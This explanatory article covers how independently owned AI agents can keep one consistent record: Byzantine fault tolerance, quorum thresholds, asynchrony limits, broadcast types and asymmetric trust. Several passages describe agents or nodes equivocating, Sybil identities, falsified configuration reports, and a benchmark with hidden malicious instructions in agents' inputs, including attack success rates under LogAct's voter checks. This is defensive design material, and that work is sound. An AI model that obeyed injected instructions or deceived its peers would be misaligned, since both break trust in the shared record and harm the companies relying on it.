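# Reaching consistent agreement among independently built AI agents that trust different peers

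## Keeping one record among agents that may fail or lie

In computing, consensus is the problem of getting several machines to agree on the same data when some of them may break down or send false messages. Computer scientists first worked on it for redundant processors that had to agree on clock times and sensor readings. The problem now also arises for AI agents, which act for a person or company by using tools, exchanging messages and making commitments. Agents with different owners often need a shared record that all of them see the same way, such as an ordered list of who has promised what to whom.

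In an invented example, five agents from five developers handle a freight shipment. Agent A acts for a manufacturer, B for a haulier, C for a warehouse, D for a customs broker and E for an insurer. They keep a common record of commitments, with entries such as "B collects 40 pallets on Tuesday" or "C keeps dock 3 free from 14:00". No company is acceptable to all five as the sole operator of the database. The haulier, for example, does not want the warehouse's server to hold the only copy of the warehouse's promise. So each participant keeps a copy, and the copies have to match.

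### The agent and its node

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes a current AI agent as a language model plus software that lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. Such an agent can decide what to propose, for example by working out which day suits the haulier or whether the insurer should accept a term. Each participant can give the separate job of signing, sending, checking and counting the messages to a node, which is ordinary software that works on the agent's behalf.

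The split exists because consensus theory assumes participants that follow a fixed procedure exactly, and language models are poorly suited to that. Their weaknesses, according to Reid and colleagues, include fabricating answers, losing track over long contexts and being sensitive to small changes in wording. A short program that counts signatures may have bugs, but rephrasing a message does not change how it counts.

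The split protects the record only as long as the agent cannot control its node. If agent C can read its node's signing key or edit the node's code, anyone who hijacks the agent also controls the node.

An agent can be unreliable even if its node works correctly. If agent B promises a lorry that the haulier does not own, five correct nodes will all record the same promise. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) made the equivalent point about hardware in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. A faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and an agreement procedure can only make every processor use the same ones.

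### Crashes, Byzantine faults and equivocation

A correct node follows the protocol throughout, while a faulty one departs from it. In a crash fault, the node works properly until it stops, and then stays silent. In a Byzantine fault, it may do anything, including sending false messages and colluding with other faulty nodes. Byzantine faults can come from a developer who cheats, an intruder with a stolen key or a software error with strange effects. A protocol designed for Byzantine faults does not have to distinguish among these causes.

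The most troublesome Byzantine behaviour is equivocation, which means telling different peers different things about the same matter. B's node might tell A that collection is on Tuesday and tell C that it is on Wednesday, and each message looks fine by itself.

Digital signatures help here because only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature for a given message, and everyone can check it. If C forwards B's signed "Wednesday" to A, who already holds B's signed "Tuesday", both know that B's node is faulty and that C did not invent the message. Only correct nodes' signatures are guaranteed against forgery, since faulty nodes may share their keys, a possibility Lamport and colleagues expressly allow for.

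### What the group wants from a protocol

Consensus has three properties, given here roughly as in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988). Agreement means no two correct nodes decide differently. Validity, in its common form, means if all nodes start with the same value, that value is the decision, which rules out a protocol that always answers "reject". Termination means every correct node eventually decides.

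Agreement and validity are safety properties, while termination is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives both terms precise meanings. A safety property forbids something bad, and any violation happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired afterwards. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, so that outcome must always remain possible. If A's copy gives dock 3 to the haulier while D's copy gives it to someone else, the record has lost safety. If the entry about dock 3 remains undecided for a week, safety is intact, and liveness may be too, because the decision could still arrive.

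A system can easily keep its record free of contradictions or accept entries without delay if it doesn't have to do both. It can avoid contradictions by accepting no entries, and it can avoid delay by letting every node write whatever it likes.

### Why the group needs more than three nodes per fault

Suppose a system has n nodes, of which at most f may be faulty, and a node accepts an entry once it holds matching messages from q different nodes, itself included. A group of nodes large enough for this is called a quorum. How large should q be?

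Faulty nodes may stay silent, so the correct ones must be able to fill a quorum by themselves:

q ≤ n − f

Two quorums must also share at least one correct node. A correct node never backs two conflicting entries, so its presence in both groups prevents one from approving Tuesday while the other approves Wednesday. Two groups of q nodes out of n have at least 2q − n members in common, and this number has to exceed the number of possible liars:

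2q − n > f

The largest q that satisfies the first line is n − f. Substituting it into the second line gives n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

With four nodes and one fault, the quorum is three. Any two groups of three share two nodes, and at most one of those is faulty. The five freight agents need a quorum of four, since any two groups of four share three nodes. A simple majority of three would be too small, because two majorities may share only one node, and that node may be faulty. Five nodes still tolerate only one Byzantine fault, and tolerating two requires seven.

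The counting shows that no quorum size works for three nodes and one fault, and without signatures no other procedure works either. Pease and colleagues showed this, overturning a general assumption that three processors could cope with one faulty one. In the freight case with only A, B and C and no signatures, suppose B announces the collection day. A hears "Tuesday" from B, and then hears from C that B said "Wednesday". Either B told A and C different days or C is misreporting, and A receives exactly the same messages in both situations. If C is faulty, A has to record Tuesday, because B is correct and said Tuesday. A cannot tell the situations apart, so it records Tuesday in both. C, who heard "Wednesday" from B and "Tuesday" from A, records Wednesday by the same reasoning. When B is faulty, the two correct nodes therefore record different days.

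Lamport and colleagues present this argument with generals and messengers, but warn readers not to trust it because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). It covers every n up to 3f by treating three blocs of at most f nodes each like the three single nodes, and it holds even if the nodes can exchange unlimited rounds of messages. Lamport and colleagues also showed that agreeing on a time to within ten minutes has the same threshold as agreeing on it exactly.

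Four nodes can reach agreement even if one is faulty. In the procedure of Pease and colleagues, B sends its value to A, C and D in the first round, and in the second these three send one another the value they received. Each then has three reports and takes the majority, or a fixed default if all three differ. If B is correct and one of the others is faulty, every correct node has at least two reports of B's true value. If B is faulty, then A, C and D are all correct and have the same three reports, whatever B sent, so they reach the same result. The general version of this method takes f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faults.

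With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues could remove the threshold and handle any number of faulty nodes. C cannot forge B's signature, so it can no longer misreport B's message. If B signs two different days, the others can catch it by comparing the signed messages. But Lamport and colleagues assumed that every message arrives and that a node can tell when an expected one is missing, which is not true of the internet.

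### What slow messages change

A synchronous network has a known upper limit on how long a message takes, so if an expected message hasn't arrived by then, its sender must be faulty. An asynchronous network has no such limit, so a crashed node looks the same as a slow one.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network if even one node may crash. This holds even when there are no Byzantine faults and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

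The goal of the proof is to find a run in which the nodes never decide. The nodes vote on whether to accept an entry, and a situation is called open if both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting situation must be open. If none were, each would always lead to acceptance or always lead to rejection. The starting situations can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one node's vote, so somewhere in that order one that always leads to acceptance would be next to one that always leads to rejection. If the node whose vote differs crashes immediately, the other nodes have the same information in both situations and must make the same decision, which is a contradiction.

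The second step shows that an open situation can stay open. If delivering a particular waiting message always settled the outcome, however long the network held it back, there would be two situations, one step apart, where its delivery meant "accept" in the first and "reject" in the second. If the extra step happened at a node other than the one receiving the message, the order of the two steps wouldn't matter. If it happened at the same node, that node could fall silent, and the others would have to decide without it, even though its pending steps could still push the outcome either way. Both cases are contradictory, so an unlucky order of delivery can keep the decision open forever, even if every message arrives and no node fails.

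This result concerns guarantees, and working systems get around it by changing an assumption. Dwork and colleagues assume that the network eventually becomes timely. In one of their models, the delay limit holds from some moment on, called the global stabilization time, and no node knows when that moment comes. A protocol that solves consensus under this assumption stays safe even if the network never becomes timely, so bad timing can delay the record but not split it. Any violation of safety would happen at some finite moment, after which the network could still become timely, and the protocol would then have failed in a run where it was supposed to work.

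According to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, it is generally easier for an attacker to slow down correct nodes until they exceed a time limit than to take control of one. The paper's protocol does not rely on timing assumptions for safety, and it tolerates faults in just under a third of the nodes, the classical maximum.

When the group must tolerate delay, signatures no longer reduce the number of nodes it needs. Dwork and colleagues found that under eventual timeliness, tolerating f crash faults takes 2f + 1 nodes and tolerating f Byzantine faults takes 3f + 1, with or without signed messages. The three-node case suggests why. A cannot wait indefinitely for C to forward what B signed, since C may be the faulty node and never send anything. So A has to be ready to act on B's message alone, and so does C. If B's node signs conflicting messages, A and C may not compare them until they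 have written different days into their copies. The signatures still prove that B's node equivocated, but too late to keep the record consistent.

Randomness offers another way around this problem. *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (Ben-Or, 1983) describes a protocol in which nodes exchange votes in rounds. A node that sees a large enough majority proposes that value to the others, a node that sees enough proposals decides, and a node that sees too few tosses a coin for its next vote. Eventually the coins fall the same way, so the nodes decide with probability 1, even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the order of delivery. The protocol would not help the freight group, because its Byzantine version requires n > 5f and so tolerates no faults among five nodes. The expected number of rounds can also grow exponentially with n. Fischer and colleagues cite a 1984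 protocol by Gabriel Bracha that improved the fault bound to ⌊(n−1)/3⌋, which allows one fault among five nodes.

### One threshold for five owners

Everything so far relies on a single number f that all participants accept. This implicitly assumes that any f nodes are as likely to fail together as any other f. That may be roughly true for replicas in one company's data centre, and the company can at least investigate whether it is.

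The freight agents, by contrast, belong to several organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from federated ones, where several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and from open environments with no central authority. In a federated system, no single organisation controls every agent. The manufacturer cannot inspect, repair or replace the insurer's node.

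Published evidence does not give the five developers much help in settling on f, either. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and count trust between agents among the things on which an agent system's security depends. Yet in the attack experiments they examined most closely, the targets were predominantly single agents, and complex multi-agent threats got less coverage. (They are careful to say that this describes their selection and not all research.)

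Suppose A's developer learns that D and E rent servers from the same small hosting company. For A, the realistic danger is that D and E go down together, and under the four-out-of-five rule the three remaining nodes could not record anything. A's developer would be willing to continue with just A, B and C. B's developer may know nothing about the hosting company, or may have audited it and consider the worry unfounded, while distrusting the warehouse for its own reasons. Raising f to 2 would satisfy A's developer in theory, but it requires more than five nodes and would make everyone guard against pairs of failures that nobody expects.

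Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, start from the view that "trust is inherently subjective". They let each node list the sets of nodes that it believes may fail together (its fail-prone sets), instead of having all nodes assume the same limit on how many may fail. They also give a test, the B3 condition, for whether these lists are compatible enough for the nodes to share a record.

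## Deciding how much agreement the record needs

Before the five freight developers list their fail-prone sets, they need to know what their nodes have to agree on. Consensus on every entry would be safe but wasteful. A list of scanned pallets can tolerate far more disorder than a booking for the last free inspection bay. Weaker services are also usually faster and can keep running when a slow network would hold up consensus.

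The options below run from the least coordination to the most, but the order is only approximate because some are ways of storing data and others are ways of sending messages.

### Signed logs compared afterwards

In the lightest arrangement, each company keeps its own log, signs every entry and shows the log to the others when a question comes up. No node has to contact another before writing an entry. Once someone else holds a signed copy of an entry, the company can't disown it or quietly change it. This is enough to reconstruct events, such as who was holding a pallet when it was damaged.

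Several 2026 proposals for agents from different organisations work at this level. Reid and colleagues recommend an audit trail assembled from log segments that each organisation signs itself. They point out that a signature proves only that the participant stands by its record, not that the action happened. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) gives each organisation its own certificate authority, with no shared root, and records every permitted action in a signed, hash-chained log. Each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain after it. Nguyen and Husain tested the design on eight simulated organisations inside a single process, so it remains unclear how well real companies could combine their logs.

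The owner of a chain can still keep two versions and show them to different people. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, deals with this by supplying short proofs that an entry is in the log and that the log has not forked.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, applies the same idea to agents. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt and publishes it to a public log, so the agent doesn't write the record of its own actions. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing in Figuera's tests. The computing time is less serious than three weaknesses: an agent that calls no services leaves no receipts, a service may collude with the agent's operator, and a log may return some genuine receipts while withholding others. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

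Signed logs also don't prevent conflicts. The warehouse's node, C, can sign a promise giving the haulier dock 3 at 14:00, and another giving the customs broker the same slot. Both signatures are valid, and both parties turn up. They can then compare logs and find good evidence against C, but only one of them can use the dock at that time.

### Data that merges without an order

Some data comes out the same whatever order the updates arrive in. Computer scientists call structures designed this way conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. Each node changes its own copy immediately, and a fixed rule merges the copies later. The simplest example is a set that only grows, where merging means taking everything in either copy:

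{pallet 1, pallet 2} ∪ {pallet 2, pallet 3} = {pallet 1, pallet 2, pallet 3}

Nodes can merge copies in any order, or merge the same copy twice, and get the same result. Nodes that have received the same updates are guaranteed to hold the same data. This is enough for the freight group's pallet scans, since no scan by the haulier can invalidate one by the warehouse.

Merging updates can break a limit that the data has to obey. Suppose the warehouse has room for one more pallet, and the nodes of A and B each reserve it while out of contact. Each reservation subtracts one from the number of free spaces, and the subtractions merge without conflict. All five copies then agree that there are minus one free spaces, which is impossible.

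### A shared register

A register holds one current value, which nodes can read or overwrite. Once a write has finished, every later read returns that value or a newer one. With a single correct writer, quorums are enough for this. The writer signs the value with a version number and stores it at a quorum. A reader asks a quorum and takes the highest version with a valid signature. Any two quorums share a correct node, so the reader can't miss a finished write.

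A register suits facts that one party sets and others look up, such as a spending limit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit. A register would have returned the lower limit if the agent had checked again.

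But even when an agent does look again, the record may change before it acts. B and D may both read "bay free" and then write their own names, and the later write erases the earlier one. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta for making agents reliable, gives a similar case. If a register must stay above zero, a checker can't approve a subtraction just by looking at the current value, because something else may change that value before the subtraction runs. The paper suggests locks or a conditional write, which succeeds only if the value is still the expected one. A conditional write is much stronger than a plain register, because the nodes have to agree on which of two simultaneous attempts came first.

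### Consistent broadcast, and paying from one's own account

In a broadcast, one sender tries to send a message to the whole group. Consistent broadcast guarantees that no two correct nodes accept different messages from the same broadcast, and that all correct nodes accept the message if the sender is correct. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) defines consistent broadcast for groups with asymmetric trust, where it requires less of the nodes' trust assumptions than stronger broadcast services do.

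The usual method uses signatures. The sender gives its message to every node, and each correct node signs at most one message per broadcast. A quorum of signatures on the same message forms a certificate, and a node accepts the message when it sees the certificate. Two conflicting certificates would require some correct node to have signed both messages.

This is enough for payments from an account with a single owner. *FastPay* (Baudet, Danezis and Sonnino, 2020) uses it to build a payment system whose servers never need to communicate with one another. The owner signs a payment order naming the recipient, the amount and the account's next sequence number. Each server checks the signature, the number and the balance, makes sure that no conflicting order is pending, and signs the order. The owner collects a quorum of these signatures into a certificate, which can be shown to the payee as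 proof that the payment will go through. Either the owner or the payee then sends the certificate to the servers, which move the money.

Suppose the five freight nodes run this system with a quorum of four. A's account holds 100 credits, and A signs two versions of payment number 7, one sending all 100 to B and the other sending them all to C. Since any two quorums share a correct node, only one version can get four signatures, so A can't spend the money twice.

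The system doesn't have to put payments from different accounts in order. Only A can take money out of A's account, and A's sequence numbers already order those payments. Deposits only add to the balance, so their order doesn't matter. A server may process a payment before it records the deposit that funded it, so Baudet and colleagues let balances on individual servers go below zero temporarily. In their laboratory tests, 20 servers handled over 80,000 payments a second, and confirmation within one continent took less than 100 milliseconds.

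The drawback is that an owner who equivocates can have their money locked permanently. If three freight nodes sign A's payment to B and two sign the one to C, neither payment reaches the required four signatures, and correct nodes will not sign another order from A until one of the two payments is confirmed. This is tolerable as a consequence of cheating, but a bug in A's payment program can have the same effect.

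*Sui Lutris* (Blackshear, Kichidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a working blockchain that combines this method with consensus. It stores data as objects, some with one owner and others shared. A transaction that changes only its sender's own objects takes effect after a broadcast, while one that touches a shared object must wait for consensus to order it. If an owner locks an object by equivocating, the object becomes usable again when the next epoch begins. Epochs lasted 24 hours on the live network at the time. In experiments, the system finalised transactions in under half a second, compared with about three seconds for leading consensus systems.

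How much a group gains from the fast path depends on what it records. Blackshear and colleagues report that about 64% of transactions up to May 2024 took the fast path. The share reached 98% on some days but fell to 1 or 2% on a few days dominated by financial applications. A freight record made up mostly of contested bookings would probably also use the fast path rarely.

Consistent broadcast also allows one node to accept a message that another never receives. A faulty sender can collect a certificate and show it only to A. Nothing contradicts the message A has accepted, but C doesn't know about it.

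### Reliable broadcast

Reliable broadcast keeps all the guarantees above and also guarantees that if one correct node accepts a message, all correct nodes eventually accept it. If all nodes have the same quorums and use signatures, they can achieve this by forwarding every certificate they accept.

The customs broker needs reliable broadcast to withdraw a clearance. With consistent broadcast alone, a faulty node at D could leave the manufacturer treating the clearance as void while the haulier still relied on it. With reliable broadcast, either every correct node eventually accepts the withdrawal or none does. A faulty sender can still ensure that none accepts it by never sending its message properly.

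However, reliable broadcast doesn't order messages from different senders. Suppose D broadcasts "clearance withdrawn" at about the same time as B broadcasts "lorry departed under clearance". The manufacturer's node accepts the withdrawal first and marks the departure as a breach. The insurer's node accepts the departure first and marks it as covered. Both nodes have the same two messages, but they disagree about whether the load is insured.

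### One ordered log, and the last slot in a calendar

An ordered log gives every correct node the same entries in the same sequence. The group can build one by running consensus on entry 1, then entry 2, and so on. Nodes that apply the same fixed rules to the log all reach the same result. At any moment one copy may be shorter than another, but the two can't have different entries at the same position.

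Suppose an inspection bay at the port belongs to none of the five companies, and its shared calendar has one slot left. The haulier's agent and the broker's agent are both honest, and both claim the slot. If the log puts the haulier's claim at position 41 and the broker's at position 42, a first-claim-wins rule gives the slot to the haulier on every copy of the log.

The method from FastPay would fail here. Each node could sign the first claim it saw for the slot, but three might sign the haulier's and two the broker's. Neither claim would reach four signatures, so the slot would stay locked. With payments, an honest owner could avoid this by signing one order at a time, but here two honest agents have caused it, and neither could have known it would happen.

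No cleverer method can avoid the need for consensus. Suppose the nodes had a procedure that always gave the last slot to exactly one claimant and told every node who it was. They could use it to settle any other question too. The haulier and the broker would each attach a proposed answer to their claim, and every node would adopt the winner's answer. Because this procedure would achieve consensus, the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues also applies to the calendar.

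Even an ordered log may not list requests in the order the agents sent them, so the broker could send its claim first and still lose. The log can also contain incorrect entries. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, argue that a shared ledger can supply the common audit and settlement records that agents with different owners lack, but can't determine whether an agent reasoned correctly or whether the information it retrieved is true.

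### LogAct's ordered log and who runs it

LogAct, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, also uses an ordered log, but for communication among the components of a single agent. Each agent has its own log. Components can append an entry, read a range of entries, check where the log ends, or wait for an entry of a certain type. Access rights depend on the entry type, so a component with permission to append votes can't append commands.

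Every action passes through the log before it happens. One component queries the language model for the next action and appends the answer as an intention. Voters, which may be fixed rules or other language models, examine the intention and append their votes. A decider counts the votes and appends "commit" or "abort". An executor carries out only committed intentions and appends the result. These votes are about whether the action is acceptable, whereas votes in a consensus protocol settle which entry comes next.

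Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions hidden in the text the agent reads. They used a 2024 model that they don't name.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| Fixed rules, with a language model able to overrule a rejection | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |

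A language model had written the rules after examining the same model's runs on the benchmark, so the drop in attacks is less impressive than it looks. A newer model, also unnamed, resisted every attack without voters and completed 91.8% of the ordinary tasks.

In a separate test closer to the freight group's situation, six agents added type annotations to a large codebase while a supervising agent read their logs and passed on useful information. They finished 17% more files than six agents without a supervisor and used 41% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

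LogAct assumes that the log is trustworthy, so none of this solves the problem of five owners. The log can run on several machines to survive crashes, but the design doesn't protect against an operator who alters it. Balakrishnan and colleagues reject Byzantine agreement partly because running 3f + 1 copies of an agent would take too many resources. That objection is weak if each company runs one agent and the group replicates only the nodes, which take few resources to run. The freight group could in principle keep LogAct's interface and put a log built by consensus underneath it. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work how several agents should coordinate their actions on a shared environment.

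### Choosing a service for each kind of entry

The group can choose how much agreement each kind of entry needs, starting with whether operations by different agents can conflict. Two operations conflict if one rules out the other or if the result depends on their order. Pallet scans don't conflict, so mergeable data is enough. Payments from separate accounts don't conflict either, but an account's owner might equivocate, so they need consistent broadcast. If every agent has to receive a message, such as the withdrawal of a clearance, the group needs reliable broadcast, plus ordering if other entries depend on the message's timing.

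Where operations by different agents do conflict, the developers should ask whether they could repair the damage if they discovered the conflict late. An apology is enough to settle a double-booked meeting room, so signed logs that the nodes compare every hour may be good enough. For more expensive commitments, Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which the people responsible can still cancel a transaction. A clearance period helps only if the conflicting claim arrives before it ends, which an asynchronous network doesn't guarantee. The group still needs a remedy for late claims, such as compensation.

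Developers shouldn't assume that their agents can undo things, either. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep records, including permissions and outstanding commitments, between tasks. They found much more research on storing and retrieving such records than on recovering from bad ones, and called rollback the rarest capability. If a conflict could send goods across a border or leave a shipment uninsured, the group should settle the order of actions before any agent acts, which requires consensus.

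Sometimes the group can avoid the conflict by giving the contested thing an owner. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention dividing an environment so that each agent controls its own part. The warehouse already owns dock 3, so the others can send their requests to C. C can announce each assignment by consistent broadcast, which stops it from validly assigning the same slot twice. C could still favour one customer or fail to answer. If the others accept that risk for the docks, they need consensus only for things like the inspection bay, where they would not accept any one company's decision.

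## Writing down whom each agent trusts

Once the freight developers have chosen a service for each kind of entry, they must tell their nodes whose messages to wait for. In Cachin and Tackmann's model, a developer does this indirectly, by listing which nodes might fail together. The node's quorums follow from that list.

### From suspicions to quorums

A's developer still worries that D and E, which share a hosting company, may go down together. Apart from that, the developer expects at most one other node to fail at a time. This gives A three fail-prone sets:

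{D, E}, {B}, {C}

The list contains only the largest groups, so it omits {D}, which {D, E} already covers. It also omits {B, D}, because A's developer assumes that B and D will never be faulty at the same time. Developers usually leave their own node out of its fail-prone sets, although Cachin and Tackmann don't require this.

Each quorum is the complement of a fail-prone set, meaning everyone who is not in it:

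| If these fail | A can act on matching messages from |
|---|---|
| D and E | A, B, C |
| B | A, C, D, E |
| C | A, B, D, E |

This way, the nodes still running can always form a quorum. A larger group that contains one of these quorums is also enough.

The more failures a developer allows for, the fewer messages the node waits for. If A's developer suspected nobody, A's only quorum would be all five nodes, and one crashed server would stop it. If the developer thought the other four might all fail together, A would be a quorum by itself and could write anything without the others' agreement. Small quorums let a node keep running when others fail, but they are less likely to overlap with other nodes' quorums, so the group has to test for that overlap before it starts.

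Complements are the standard choice of quorum, though Cachin and Tackmann point out that smaller groups can be enough. With ten nodes that all allow for one fault, the complements have nine members, but groups of six would do because any two of them share at least two nodes.

A kernel of a node is a minimal set of nodes that overlaps every one of that node's quorums. A's kernels are {A} and every pair of other nodes except {D, E}, which doesn't overlap the quorum {A, B, C}. If all the members of one of its kernels stay silent, A can't complete a quorum. As long as A's assumption holds, at least one of its quorums consists entirely of correct nodes, so every kernel contains a correct node. If B and D report the same thing, A therefore knows that at least one correct node reported it. A can't conclude this when the same report comes only from D and E, since both may be lying.

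### Five agents with different opinions

Cachin and Tackmann give an example with five participants, numbered 1 to 5, each of which trusts itself. The table lists their assumptions and everything that follows from them.

| Agent | Fail-prone sets | Quorums | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | {1,3,4,5}, {1,2,4,5}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,3,4} | {1}, and any two of 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | {1}, {3}, {4}, {5} | {2,3,4,5}, {1,2,4,5}, {1,2,3,5}, {1,2,3,4} | {2}, and any two of 1, 3, 4, 5 |
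| 3 | {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,4}, {2,5} | {2,3,5}, {2,3,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,3,4} | {3}, {1,2}, {4,5} |
| 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {5} | {2,3,4,5}, {1,3,4,5}, {1,2,4,5}, {1,2,3,4} | {4}, and any two of 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | {2,4} | {1,3,5} | {1}, {3}, {5} |

Agents 1, 2 and 4 make the usual assumption that any one of the others may fail, but never two together. Each therefore waits for itself and three others.

Agent 3 groups the others into two pairs, 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. It assumes that one member of each pair may fail, even at the same time, but never both members of the same pair. It therefore needs itself and one member of each pair.

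Agent 5 suspects only agents 2 and 4, and considers 1 and 3 completely reliable. Its only quorum excludes both suspects, so they can neither persuade it nor delay it. But if either 1 or 3 stops, agent 5 stops too.

Matching messages from agents 1, 3 and 5 are enough for agents 3 and 5 to act, while agent 1 has to wait for a fourth matching message. This difference is acceptable because the five sets of assumptions pass the compatibility test.

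### What counts as one participant

All of this assumes that the group knows who its members are. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities, and if each is counted, that party can outvote everyone else.

Suppose the freight group goes back to the ordinary n > 3f rule and lets anyone register. The warehouse's developer adds ten nodes, bringing the total to 15. The group now believes it can tolerate four faults with a quorum of 11. C and its ten copies make 11, so the warehouse can approve any entry by itself.

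Fail-prone sets limit the damage only from identities that a developer recognises as suspect. If A's developer adds all ten newcomers to each of A's fail-prone sets, A's quorums stay the same. If the developer overlooks one newcomer, it will be in every one of A's quorums, because each quorum contains every node outside one of A's fail-prone sets. That newcomer could then stop A by staying silent.

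It makes sense to count whoever controls a signing key as one participant. A developer may run three copies of a node in case one crashes, but the three should act as one participant. If they have to appear separately, the other developers should put all three in the same fail-prone set. The same applies to two agents operated by a single company, even if they have different names and customers.

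Identity schemes for agents help with only part of this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* (2026) and found that authentication was the most mature part of the field. The SPIFFE standard, for example, gives a running program a short-lived certificate after checking properties such as which software image it was started from. The certificate identifies the connected program but doesn't show what it will do next, and thousands of copies of one agent can each hold a valid certificate. Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents uses "Agent Cards", which describe an agent and name its operator. The operator writes the card and can sign it, but no outside party checks the contents.

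Nguyen and Husain check an agent's configuration as well as its identity. Each request carries a signed report of the agent's current model, tools and system prompt, which the receiving organisation compares with the approved versions. In their tests, the key and certificate did not reveal when GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced an agent's approved model, because both stayed the same. The configuration check caught every swap. But the calling agent's own host produces the report, so an intruder who controls the host can falsify it.

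Even a perfect check of this kind would not show that two agents are independent, since a Sybil attacker can run approved software under every name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes such an attacker in its threat model, with many distinct identities that are each individually valid. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current standard guarantees that AI voters can be counted as distinct. Schemes that give each human one identity rely on biometrics or social ties. Agents have neither, and they are very easy to copy.

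Reid and colleagues avoid the problem by counting people. They recommend at most one root credential per person, and a visible link from every agent to the person or organisation responsible for it, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. This would expose the warehouse's ten extra nodes if the warehouse registered them honestly, but not if ten employees each registered one on its behalf.

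Five companies that already have contracts with one another can use a much simpler solution that isn't available to an open network of agents. They can admit one node per company, exchange keys when they sign the contract, and check who owns whom.

### Grouping peers by what they share

Independent owners may still depend on the same things. A cloud failure can take several nodes offline at once, and a malicious update from a tool supplier can corrupt every agent that installs it. A court order can force all the companies in one country to stop or to hand over their keys. An outside contractor that operates two companies' nodes can make both send false messages.

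Suppose A's developer learns that B and D use the same base model, the underlying language model on which a developer builds an agent, and that C and E buy customs data from the same supplier. Together with the shared hosting of D and E, this gives A new fail-prone sets:

{D, E}, {B, D}, {C, E}

The old sets {B} and {C} are no longer needed because the new ones contain them. A's quorums are now {A, B, C}, {A, C, E} and {A, B, D}, and the last two share only A. If the developer also fears that the hosting company could fail while the shared model is making an error, {D, E} and {B, D} merge into {B, D, E}, which leaves A and C as a quorum of two. Listing more such coincidences can shrink the quorums further, until A consults almost no other agents.

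Senn and Cachin (2025), in *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes*, make this kind of grouping systematic by arranging nodes in a grid by attributes such as operating system and location. Each node chooses the attribute it considers the best predictor of failure. It can then survive many faults among nodes that share a value of that attribute, plus a smaller number elsewhere. The available choices are compatible by design, so nodes don't first have to agree on compatible assumptions, which would itself require compatible assumptions.

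The method needs exactly one node for every combination of values, and Senn and Cachin consider only attributes with at least four values. Two attributes therefore require at least 16 nodes, which is more than the freight group has.

Unlike a shared cloud, a shared base model may affect the agents without affecting their nodes. If nodes only count and sign messages, two agents can make the same reasoning error without either node becoming faulty. A shared model matters for fail-prone sets if a node's signature is supposed to certify that its agent has checked the entry, if the agent can access its node's key, or if the same coding model wrote both nodes' software and left the same bug in each.

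### How often different models make the same mistake

If signatures depend on the agents' judgement, the developers need to know whether models from different companies fail independently. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest they don't.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other covering 71 models on 14,042. On the 349-model leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random wrong answers. On the 71-model leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Sharing a developer raised the agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard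 and 2 on the second. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after allowing for their developer.

Random guessing is a rather weak comparison, though. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two unrelated models may both fall for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer was to other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question, and corrected the shared errors for chance:

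κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs would fail together without looking at their benchmark answers. They collected ordinary responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed each pair of models' texts together to measure how much they had in common, after removing the effect of how often each character appeared. κ averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, which is about half as much but still above chance. Developers could run this test on one another's models without access to their inner workings. The evidence is still only a correlation across pairs of bare models, and Tieman and Markou haven't yet tried the test on agents with tools and memory.

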